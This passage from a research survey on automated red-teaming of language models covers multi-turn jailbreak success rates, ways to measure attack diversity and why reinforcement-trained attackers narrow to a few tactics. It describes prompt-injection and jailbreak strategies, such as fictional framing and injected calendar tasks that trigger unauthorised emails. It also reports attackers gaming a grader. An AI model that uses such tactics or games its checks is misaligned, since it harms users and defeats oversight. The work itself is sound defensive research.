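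The bias is largest for the seeds on which attacks succeed least often. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a real success and still a 1% chance of a false alarm, only one in 11 first flags is real. Reviewers with limited time should therefore start with the seeds that took the most attempts. If they reject a flagged response, the attacker should resume work on that seed with its remaining attempts.

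### Turns within a conversation

Within a conversation, the chance of success can change from one turn to the next. If $h_t$ is the chance of success at turn $t$ for a conversation that has not yet succeeded, the chance of success by turn $T$ is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

$h_t$ is constant across fresh attempts at one seed. Over the turns of a conversation, it may rise as the attacker builds a harmless-looking context, or fall as the attack's purpose becomes easier for the target to detect.

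After a refusal, an attacker can reply to it or go back and replace the message that the target refused. Going back removes the refusal from the conversation, so the final conversation contains fewer responses than the target gave. *MT-JailBench*, which compares five multi-turn attacks, therefore limits the total number of exchanges as well as the retries. With three retries allowed per turn and ten exchanges in all, an attacker that keeps being refused can run out of exchanges during its third turn.

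Later turns often seem to add little to the success rate. *ADVERSA*'s four successes all came within two turns. *PsychJail* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, with 543 test prompts for each of four targets. Successful attacks took between 1.20 and 1.37 turns on average, with a median of 1, and success rates stopped rising by turn 5. But *PsychJail* trained its attacker with a reward that shrinks with each turn, and this training, like that of *ADVERSA*'s attacker, did little to encourage slow approaches, so neither result shows that they fail. *PsychJail* also warns against averaging an attacker's tactics over whole conversations, since most of the later turns come after the attack has already succeeded.

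The success rate can fall at later turns even if the target does not become more resistant, because conversations with vulnerable seeds succeed and drop out. Suppose half the seeds have a 50% chance of success at every turn and the other half have none. At the first turn, 25% of conversations succeed. Only a third of the remaining conversations involve a vulnerable seed, so 17% of those succeed at the second turn. At the third turn, 10% of the conversations still running succeed.

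To test directly whether conversation history makes the target more or less likely to comply, researchers could send the same message at the end of a long conversation and on its own, then compare how often the target complies. Using the same message keeps drift in the attacker's messages out of the result, but the message has to make sense alone, which rules out some multi-turn attacks.

### Conversations against repeated single messages

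Studies of multi-turn attacks often compare a whole conversation with a single message. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% within five turns and 35% for a single turn. It attributes the difference to the attacker's use of earlier replies and suggests that long exchanges weaken the target's defences. However, if all seeds were equally vulnerable, five separate single-turn attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed on 88% of seeds, about the same as the conversation. If instead the same 35% of seeds succeeded every time, repeated attempts would stay at 35%, and the conversation itself would explain the higher rate. We cannot tell from the two published rates which of these is closer to the truth.

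*MultiBreak* makes a closer comparison by testing conversations and single-message attacks on the same harmful goals, with one attempt per goal. Conversations had higher success rates, which rose further with more turns. But one attempt at a conversation can include six target responses, while a single message gets only one. The single messages also came from a different attack generator, so the comparison can't separate the effect of conversation from differences in the attackers' skill.

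*MT-JailBench* shows how much the budget matters even among multi-turn attacks. It ran five of them on 159 HarmBench goals, first with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges, then with no more than ten and no restarts. These are the success rates per goal against GPT-5:

| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
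| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moved from last place to second, and on the other three targets it came first under the strictest conditions. Attacks that backtrack repeatedly or start again with a new approach lost the most from the smaller budget. Because that budget also ruled out restarts, the results don't separate the effects of having fewer exchanges and staying in one conversation. Success rates dropped further when three judges had to agree. False positives may also explain part of this drop, since a permissive judge that checks every reply has several chances to end the attack by wrongly declaring it a success.

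Another experiment in *MT-JailBench* comes closer to testing repetition. It compared repeated runs of Crescendo's single fixed strategy, which varied only through random sampling, with X-Teaming runs that each followed a different prepared strategy. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming climbed more slowly, but they ended at similar levels, so repeating one good strategy was about as effective as planning many. Each run was a whole conversation for both methods.

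Few studies seem to compare conversations with repeated single messages at equal numbers of queries. A study could allow ten target responses per seed and use them for a ten-turn conversation, two five-turn conversations or ten separate messages, all written by the same attacker model. The judge would have to score every response in each condition, because scoring all ten separate replies but only the last reply of a conversation would give the separate messages ten times as many chances of a false positive. The ten-turn conversation would still take more computation, because the target processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If all messages and replies are the same length, the target processes 100 messages of input over ten turns, compared with ten for the separate attempts.

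## How the diversity of attacks is measured

An attacker that succeeds 200 times may have found 200 different attacks or used one attack 200 times. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the target's developer learns far more from 200 different attacks. Tava argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside the success rate.

A narrow set of attacks can also make a target look safer than it is. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind test of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads). With 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to a single technique. The general attacker evidently hadn't exhausted that technique.

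### Four ways in which attacks differ

Attacks can differ in wording, harm topic, tactic (the approach meant to get the target to comply) and the weakness they exploit. Two attacks on the bookshop chatbot that must not give away endings can match in some of these respects and differ in others.

| Pair of attacks | Wording | Topic | Tactic | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user claims to be the author's editor and asks for the ending, then does so again in other words | Different | Same | Same | Probably the same |
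| The "editor" asks for the ending, then for a customer's address | Nearly the same | Different | Same | Probably the same |
| The "editor" asks for the ending, then a quiz host does | Different | Same | Different | Possibly the same |
| The editor's request is in the user's message, then in a web page the chatbot reads | Same | Same | Same | Probably different |

The editor and quiz-host attacks may both succeed because the chatbot accepts any innocent-sounding reason for a request, in which case one fix would stop both. The request in the web page succeeds only if the chatbot also follows instructions in documents.

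Much of the topic variety comes from the seed prompts, so the attacks from a model with only one tactic can look diverse if its seeds cover many subjects. Beutel and colleagues saw this in their own attacks, some of which used the same satirical newspaper format for quite different harmful requests.

Weaknesses are hard to observe because researchers see only the target's behaviour. *Auto-RT* (2025) uses an indirect test. It builds defences against the strategies from a first round, attacks again and measures the new success rate. A high rate suggests that the later attacks exploit something the defences did not fix. However, if the defences only recognise the old wording, a reworded attack could exploit the same weakness and look new.

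### Comparing the texts of attacks

Self-BLEU measures how much an attacker's attacks overlap in wording. It adapts BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts how many of a text's words and short phrases also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's other attacks as the references, so a low score means little repetition. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses a version based on single words as its main diversity measure, to match earlier studies.

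Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording, so it doesn't capture meaning. "Who did it?" and "Name the killer" count as completely different because they share no words, though they ask for the same thing. Two attacks with the same long introduction count as similar even if their tactics differ. *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* (2025) wrongly describes Self-BLEU as a measure of semantic similarity.

Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An encoder model turns each attack into a vector $x_i$, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The mean embedding distance over $n$ attacks is

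$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_j)\big).$$

Published versions of this measure differ. *CoFiBreak* (2026) halves each distance, so the same attacks would score half what they do under this formula. It also distinguishes diversity among attacks on the same goal from diversity across goals. An attacker that writes one text per goal and repeats it on every attempt scores zero within goals but may score well across them.

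Differences in topic can also hide similarities in tactic. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the part of each vector that reflects the attack's goal and compare the rest, which they call style. Style in this sense includes tone and length as well as tactic. In their prompt-injection experiment, overall diversity ranged only from 0.20 to 0.23 across four methods, while style diversity ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. They also found that an attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks.

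### Counting groups of attacks

If researchers can sort attacks into groups, for instance by tactic, they can measure how evenly the successes are spread. With a share $p_i$ of successes in group $i$ and $K$ possible groups, the Shannon entropy and its normalised form are

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{H}{\ln K}.$$

Normalised entropy is 0 if every success falls in one group and 1 if all groups are equally common.

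Suppose attacker A has 200 successes in five groups of 180, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The shares are 0.9, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so

$$H=0.095+0.129+0.105+0.078+0.046=0.453,\qquad H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{0.453}{1.609}\approx0.28.$$

The effective number of groups, $e^H$, is easier to interpret. It is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy. For attacker A it is $e^{0.453}\approx1.6$, so A's successes are less varied than an even split between two groups, even though they fall into five.

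The Gini-Simpson index, $1-\sum p_i^2$, is the chance that two successes drawn at random with replacement come from different groups. For A it is 0.19. Taxonomy coverage is the share of categories in a fixed list that have at least one success. The table compares A with two other attackers, using a list of five categories.

| | A: 180, 8, 6, 4, 2 | B: 100, 100, 0, 0, 0 | C: 40 in each |
|---|---|---|---|
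| Taxonomy coverage | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.28 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Effective number of groups | 1.6 | 2 | 5 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A and C have the same coverage because one success in a category counts as much as 180. A ranks last on the other measures. The Gini-Simpson index gives rare groups very little weight, so it could miss an important attack that succeeded only twice. Normalised entropy depends on the number of categories listed. With 34 categories instead of five, A's score would fall to 0.13, while its effective number would stay at 1.6.

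These measures also ignore how different the groups are, so five minor variations on one tactic can count as five groups. The meaning of "entropy" needs checking too, because *Graph of Attacks with Pruning* uses the word for a measure of wording, based on how evenly the attacks use their vocabulary.

The Vendi score extends the effective number to attacks that nobody has sorted into groups. Researchers put the similarities between all pairs of $n$ attacks into a matrix, divide it by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

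$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big),$$

which is 1 if all the attacks are identical and $n$ if no two have anything in common. Suppose 100 attacks consist of two unrelated texts, each repeated 50 times. Their mean embedding distance is about 0.5. A hundred different attacks, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, have the same mean distance. The Vendi score separates the two cases, at 2 for the repeated texts and about 19 for the different ones. But it relies on the same embeddings, so it still can't tell whether a difference lies in the topic, the tactic or the filler.

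Many attacks combine several techniques and so belong to more than one group. The Jaccard distance between the technique sets $S$ and $T$ of two attacks is

$$1-\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}.$$

If one attack combines a claim of authority with urgency and another combines it with role play, they share one of three techniques, so the distance is 2/3. The mean distance over all pairs shows how much an attacker reuses techniques. This measure treats any two techniques as equally different, and it tends to be higher for attacks labelled with fewer techniques because small sets overlap less.

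### Comparing attackers at equal sample size

An attacker with more successes has had more chances to reach a rare group, so counts of distinct attacks are comparable only at the same number of successes. Ecologists have this problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Their solution, rarefaction, is to calculate how many species a smaller random sample would contain. If $n_i$ of an attacker's $N$ successes fall in group $i$, a random subset of $k$ successes contains on average

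$$\sum_i\left[1-\binom{N-n_i}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}\right]$$

groups. For attacker A, a random 20 of the 200 successes contain 2.6 groups on average. A rival with 20 successes in three groups has therefore done slightly better than A at equal sample size, despite A's total of five.

The Good-Turing estimator addresses what the attacker has not yet found. It estimates the chance that the next success belongs to a new group as the number of groups seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the number of successes. If 10 of 200 successes are the only ones in their group, the estimate is 5%. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting, gives the identity behind it, which for $n$ successes is

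$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

Each term on the right is the chance that $n-1$ successes all miss group $i$ and the next one falls in it.

The 5% could come from one unseen group or from 50 rarer ones. An estimate of the number of unseen groups "cannot be made without additional assumptions", as *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015) notes about a similar problem in physics. *STADS* (2018) applied the species analogy to software testing, where the unseen species are program behaviours that no test has triggered.

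Both methods assume that successes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but an adapting attacker changes what it tries. If it finds one reliable tactic and repeats it, successes that are alone in their group become a smaller share of all successes, and the Good-Turing estimate falls towards zero even if the target has many weaknesses that the attacker never tried. If an attacker instead works through a list of 30 techniques and stops after one success with each, every group has one success and the estimate is 100%, although the attacker may have finished its list.

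Rarefaction remains a fair way to compare finished collections of attacks, but it doesn't show what a shorter run would have found. A random subset mixes early and late successes, and an adapting attacker's early successes may be much more or much less varied than its late ones.

### False positives that look like variety

A judge's false positives can inflate measured diversity as well as the success rate. Suppose 180 of 200 reported successes are real and use the same tactic, while the other 20 are failed attacks, each using a tactic that appears only once. The number of tactics that seem to work rises from 1 to 21, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new tactic is 10%. The effective number of tactics rises only from 1 to 1.9, so it is much less sensitive to scattered errors than coverage is.

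Coverage also takes little work to check, because only the categories with very few successes depend on a handful of verdicts. In this example, reading 20 responses would remove the error. Although false positives can add variety, they can also make the attacker look more repetitive than it is if they all come from one kind of attack.

### ASPIRE's count of distinct vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that looks for prompt injections in AI agents. It defines a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, such as an unauthorised email caused by a fake task in a calendar entry. Each combination counts once, however often it succeeds. Automated rules must confirm the consequence, and the record of the agent's actions must link it to the injected text, which should limit false positives.

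ASPIRE combines an "explore" component that looks for new vulnerabilities with an "exploit" component that builds on promising ones. The explore component alone found 81 distinct combinations and succeeded in 40.0% of tests. The exploit component alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests but found only 24 distinct combinations. Together, they found 96 and succeeded in 52.4% of tests.

The total of 96 depends on how finely the researchers divide each part, because a finer division can turn one vulnerability into several. They list 27 injection environments in one table and 40 in another. Without a total number of possible combinations, the figure of 96 also doesn't measure coverage.

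He and colleagues calculate normalised entropy and the Gini-Simpson index over the distinct combinations. Because repeats are removed first, these scores can't show that an attacker used one combination 180 times, although the stated aim is to detect repetitive attacks. The normalised entropy for injection methods was between 0.77 and 0.79 across four attacker models. Using about four of the six possible methods equally often would give the same score.

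For consequences, the strongest attacker model had a normalised entropy of 0.903 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736. These scores cannot both describe the 43 consequences counted in the paper, because normalised entropy over 43 groups can be at most about 0.67 when the Gini-Simpson index is 0.736. The scores must refer to broader categories or to averages over separate tests.

Defences affected the number of distinct combinations and the success rate differently. PI-Guard, which detects injected text, lowered the success rate on one benchmark from 52.4% to 42.0% and left 84 of the 96 combinations. MELON, which checks whether the agent's actions follow from the user's task, lowered the success rate only to 51.0% but left 78 combinations. Fewer successes would by themselves produce fewer distinct combinations, so part of each drop in combinations may reflect the smaller sample. The paper gives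 no diversity scores for rival attackers because they hardly ever succeeded.

### AutoPI and the problem of circularity

AutoPI builds its attacks from a taxonomy with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. It writes an injection for each sub-technique, then revises those that fail. Damianakis and Psounis, who created the taxonomy, also use it to measure AutoPI's coverage. An attacker that works through a taxonomy will probably score well when measured against it, and a rival's technique does not count if the taxonomy omits it.

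Three calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques in every attacker's successful injections. Each call saw only the text, not the technique that AutoPI had intended, and a technique counted if at least two calls found it. Of AutoPI's successful injections from the sweep, 78% were labelled with the intended technique, so the labels do not simply repeat the instructions.

However, all three labels come from one model, which may make the same mistake three times. The accuracy check used 64 texts, and one of the researchers decided only the labels on which trial runs had disagreed. A single call had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sub-techniques when compared with the resulting reference labels.

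Damianakis and Psounis added two checks for circularity. First, they compared attackers at equal sample size by averaging over random subsets, which is in effect rarefaction. Second, they measured embedding diversity, which needs no taxonomy. Before computing the embeddings, they replaced each attack's goal with placeholders. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

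| Attacker | Techniques, all successes | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean Jaccard distance | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 | 22.9 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 16.5 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 3.4 |

AutoPI covered nine more techniques than PIMiner, but only 2.5 more at equal sample size. The two had nearly equal embedding diversity, and a second encoder put PIMiner ahead. This is partly because AutoPI begins every scenario with the same fixed injection, which accounts for 98 of its successes. In scenarios where that injection fails, AutoPI covered 26.0 techniques to PIMiner's 20.8 in samples of 132, and had higher embedding diversity with both encoders.

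Sample size also affects which attacker appears more diverse. With eight successes each on AgentDojo, PIMiner covers 14.3 techniques and AutoPI 10.1, because each PIMiner injection combines more techniques, but AutoPI leads from 60 successes onwards. On a second benchmark with 41 scenarios, PIMiner again covers more techniques in eight successes (16.9 compared with 8.8), but AutoPI's attacks differ more from one another (mean Jaccard distance of 0.90 compared with 0.75). A curve of techniques against sample size would be more informative than a comparison at any single size.

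The paper reports that its attacker covered 25% to 400% more classes than rival attackers did against Claude Haiku 5.5. Its attacker covered five classes, and the rivals covered one to four. Each attacker had only four to six successes, which is too few to rank them.

The checks make it unlikely that AutoPI's variety is only a product of its taxonomy, but they support a smaller lead than 31 techniques to 22. A stronger check would label every attacker's successful attacks using a taxonomy from other researchers. This would require no new attacks, since Damianakis and Psounis have released their attacks.

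AutoPI's greater variety also came with a lower success rate. With 529 attempts per scenario, the full sweep broke 42.9% of scenarios, while a version that only revised the fixed injection broke 67.0% but covered just 20 techniques.

### Comparison with human judgement

No study seems to have tested systematically whether any of these scores matches people's judgements of how different two attacks are. The nearest evidence comes from Beutel and colleagues, who observed that attacks from an attacker trained with a reward for novelty seemed highly diverse by their measures but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". They read examples and did not run a blind comparison.

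Two other papers give further evidence that the measures can disagree. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues that rewarding embedding diversity does not necessarily produce variety in attack style or kind of harm. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. Without the requirement to cover all six threat categories, its attacker found vulnerabilities in only two, but the diversity score fell only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78. The paper describes the score as "semantic, syntactic, or logical diversity", so it is unclear which kind of variety stayed high.

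Researchers could test the scores directly by showing people pairs of successful attacks and asking separately whether the two share a topic and whether they share a tactic. They could then check which score best predicts each answer. The pairs should include reworded copies of one attack and attacks that use different tactics in similar wording, since the scores are most likely to mislead in these cases. People cannot see the underlying weakness either, so finding out which attacks share one would still require an experiment in which developers fix one weakness and check which attacks stop working.

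## What repeated training rounds do to attack diversity

An attacker model that starts with many tactics often finishes training with only a few. Tava observed this narrowing, called mode collapse, while training an attacker and a target together. Much of it follows from the usual training objective, because an attacker scores best on that objective by relying mostly on its most successful tactic.

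### Why rewarding success narrows an attacker

Most reinforcement learning methods reward the attacker for success and penalise it for moving away from the model it started as, which keeps the attacks fluent. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model writes attack $x$, $p(x)$ the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and $r(x)$ its average reward. Training then maximises

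$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the attacker has moved from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible attacker is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(x)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when $p=p^*$.

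Suppose the starting model uses two types of attack equally often, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. The best attacker uses the stronger type $e^{0.3/\beta}$ times as often as the weaker one. This ratio is 1.8 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 400 at $\beta=0.05$, so the weaker type's share of attacks falls from 35% to 0.25%. The target is just as vulnerable to attacks of the weaker type as before, but a developer who reads the attacks will hardly ever see one.

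Two types with equal rewards would keep their starting shares at any $\beta$, so the narrowing at the optimum comes from differences in reward. In practice, chance also reduces diversity. If an attacker writes a group of 16 attacks per goal and uses some tactic 1% of the time, 85% of the groups will contain no example of that tactic and so provide no training signal about it.

In practice, attacker models may also stop well short of the optimum. Tava's penalty has a weight of 0.005, and at that weight the formula predicts that the weaker type of attack would almost disappear. Yet one of Tava's runs ended with four tactics that each accounted for between 17% and 32% of the successes. The weight isn't directly comparable with $\beta$, because Tava rescales rewards within each group of attacks. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of change than its size.

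### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues (2024) proposed adding a second reward for attacks that differ in wording and meaning from the attacker's earlier ones. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared this method with plain reward training and their own method on five targets.

Plain reward training collapsed to almost a single prompt, which worked 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it, the target it had trained against, but never on nine of ten other targets. The novelty reward produced diverse but ineffective prompts against well-defended targets. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, these prompts had a mean embedding distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for Lee and colleagues' own method, but none succeeded. A diversity score that includes failed attacks would therefore rank the novelty reward above Lee and colleagues' method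 on this target.

The novelty method did find attacks on targets with weaker defences. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) later tested it on four newer targets. Each target was fine-tuned to refuse 1,024 attacks from one method, then tested on attacks from several methods. Targets trained on the novelty method's attacks withstood 82.9% of the test attacks on average, and those trained on attacks from plain reward training withstood 81.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Both tests come from researchers who were proposing a rival method, and two people worked on both papers, so the novelty reward might do better in tests by other researchers.

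### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues' own method trains the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which aims to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Their reward is

$$R(x)=t(x)^{1/\beta}\,p_0(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $t(x)$ is the geometric mean of the classifier's harmfulness scores for the target's replies, and $\gamma$ controls how much fluent text counts. Training minimises

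$$\big(\log Z+\log p(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2,$$

which is zero for every prompt only when $p(x)=R(x)/Z$. The loss can be calculated for any prompt, including old successes that the attacker no longer writes, so training can go on using attacks that would otherwise be forgotten.

This still leaves pressure toward a narrower range of attacks. If two equally fluent types of attack score 0.9 and 0.6, the weaker type makes up 40% of the attacks at $\beta=1$ but only 0.03% at $\beta=0.05$. Lee and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1 and found that the GFlowNet alone usually lost a lot of either diversity or success.

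They therefore added a second stage. It collects every prompt from the first stage that scored above a threshold, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, giving a prompt that only just passed the same weight as the best one. The table shows the results when each attacker trained against Gemma-2b-it and then attacked ten other models.

| Training method | Success on Gemma-2b-it | Success on ten other targets |
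|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| Novelty reward | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

The second stage took under 5% of the training time but accounts for most of the success. However, it depends on the first stage for variety. The novelty method produced no successful prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat, so there was nothing for the second stage to imitate.

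Yun and colleagues later found that GFlowNet attacks were less varied than their embeddings suggested. Many fell into one category of harm, such as slightly reworded requests for a particular person's home address. They proposed measuring the chance that two prompts belong to different categories, which is close to the Gini-Simpson index. By that measure, both the GFlowNet and the novelty method had much less diversity.

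### Separating goals from attacks

In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write a varied list of goals before training, each with its own yes/no question for the judge. They also converted an existing collection of human-written attacks into goals. The attacks from these two sources didn't have to work at first, because reinforcement learning would make them effective.

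When each goal has its own reward, the formula for the best attacker applies within each goal. The attacker can't abandon a difficult topic for an easy one, but it can still use the same tactic on every topic. Beutel and colleagues found that it often did. They then let the attacker make several attempts in a row, showed it the earlier ones, and rewarded it for succeeding in a different style. They report that this made the attacks more diverse while keeping them effective.

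The separation also depends on how the rewards combine. For unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues average the answer to the goal's question with the score of a general moderation system. A harmful reply on the wrong subject can therefore earn up to half the maximum reward. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, multiply instead. Their judge rates a reply from 0 to 10 for relevance ($a$), harm ($c$) and detail ($d$), and the reward is

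$$\frac{a(c+d)}{200},$$

so an irrelevant reply earns nothing.

### Varied wording, same tactic

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also tested whether more randomness in an attacker's word choice would keep its attacks varied. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed GPT-4.1. The first was trained without any remedy. The second received a bonus for randomness when its word choice became too predictable, or low in entropy. The third had its updates rebalanced to keep entropy steady. Each copy then wrote eight attacks per goal.

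| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Rebalanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means less repetition) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance within a goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the wording more varied but lowered attack success by ten points, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the copies without the bonus almost always presented the request as fiction. The bonus added a few professional settings but no really different approach. An attacker can have high entropy and still use a single tactic, because the same fictional framing can be worded in many ways. The comparison has no scores for the untrained attacker, so it shows that the remedies did little but not how much diversity the attacker lost in training.

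Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to reward differences in strategy, though they didn't test one. Red-Bandit does something similar by giving each attack style its own adapter, but someone has to choose the styles beforehand.

### SEAS: old attackers against new targets

All these remedies leave the target unchanged. Updating the target as well lowers the reward for attacks it has learned to resist, which should push the attacker towards new ones. It also makes success rates harder to interpret, because both models change in each round.

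*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by testing attackers and targets from different rounds against each other. Both models started as Llama-3-8B. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 seed prompts, and the target gave five replies to each attack. Llama Guard 2 labelled each round's 125,000 replies. *SEAS* then trained the attacker to prefer successful attacks over failed ones, and the target to prefer its safe replies over its unsafe ones. The success rates below are per attempt.

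| Attacker | Original target | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Over three rounds of safety training, the target learned to resist the attacks it had faced. The original attacker's success rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1%, and the success rate of a separate set of human-written attacks fell from 20.4% to 2.5%. Testing only the current attacker on the current target would miss this improvement, because that success rate went from 54.9% to 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%.

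In the last column, the final target looks very safe against the original attacker and very unsafe against the newest one. The target clearly still had weaknesses, unless many of the 74% are false successes. The table can't rule that out, because Llama Guard 2 labelled the training data for both models and also produced these rates. The table also doesn't show how many different tactics the newest attacker used.

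### Active Attacks: retraining the target and resetting the attacker

Yun and colleagues update the target specifically to increase attack diversity. At regular intervals, they fine-tune it to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to the starting model and clear its memory of earlier attacks.

In the earlier example at $\beta=0.05$, the first attacker uses the stronger attack type almost exclusively. Suppose the target then learns to refuse that type, so the type's reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The weaker type still has a reward of 0.6, so a fresh attacker will learn to use it about 22,000 times as often as the stronger one. Each attacker uses almost only one type, but their combined attacks cover both. Starting from a fresh attacker matters because the first one has almost stopped writing the weaker type and would rarely produce an example of it to learn from.

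Yun and colleagues found that diversity across categories of harm rose with each round and levelled off after about five. The target's extra training took 78 minutes, compared with more than 22 hours for the attacker. They also fine-tuned one target on attacks from the ordinary GFlowNet and another on attacks from their own method, then tested each target against the other method's attacks. The GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time, and the new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time.

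The abstract presents these figures as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times, but they come from different attackers facing different targets. Because 0.07% is so close to zero, a few extra successes would also change the ratio a lot. The 31.28% is informative by itself because it shows that training on GFlowNet attacks left many weaknesses unfixed.

The evidence that the method works with other judges is weaker. Yun and colleagues report a success rate of 87.35% with a different classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.15. They report exactly the same figures for another experiment in the paper that used the original classifier, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

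### GPT-Red: many targets at once

In preliminary experiments for OpenAI's GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a problem known as mode collapse. To prevent this, they trained it against many targets with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. The attacker can query a target several times before it submits an attack, which lets it look for that target's weaknesses.

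Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed targets and tried the attacks for each target on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, which shows that the attacker adapted to its targets. But it could have done so with only one tactic per target, or nine in all. They also report strong diversity within a single scenario, but they judged this by reading examples and give no diversity score.

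Like Diao and colleagues, they tested attackers from different stages of training on targets from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better against every version of the target. Attackers trained against a fixed target did well mainly against that target and were more likely to collapse. During training, the attack success rate repeatedly dropped as the target learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks came later.

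Some successful attacks exploited the grading. In one, the target had to avoid symbols, and a reply in another language triggered the programmed check. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common among their attackers' tricks. A count of different attacks would include these cases unless someone removed them first.

GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% on a set of prompt-injection scenarios it had not trained on. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. The SEAS table has three similar cases, in which a target faces the attacker whose attacks it has just trained on. The success rates in those cases were 16.4%, 14.6% and 24.9%, and they rose to 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0% after one more round of attacker training. The rise might be smaller for GPT-5.6, because Diao and colleagues' models were far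 smaller and GPT-Red can adjust its attacks by querying the target. Testing GPT-5.6 against a version of GPT-Red that had trained against it would show whether this is so.

### How Tava measured the loss of diversity

Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported, using a definition of narrowing fixed before training. The target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model with its own LoRA adapter, and the HarmBench classifier was the judge. In each round, the attacker was updated twice, each time on 16 new attacks for each of 96 goals. The target was then updated once to prefer a short refusal over the harmful replies it had just given. It also trained on ordinary requests so that it wouldn't refuse everything.

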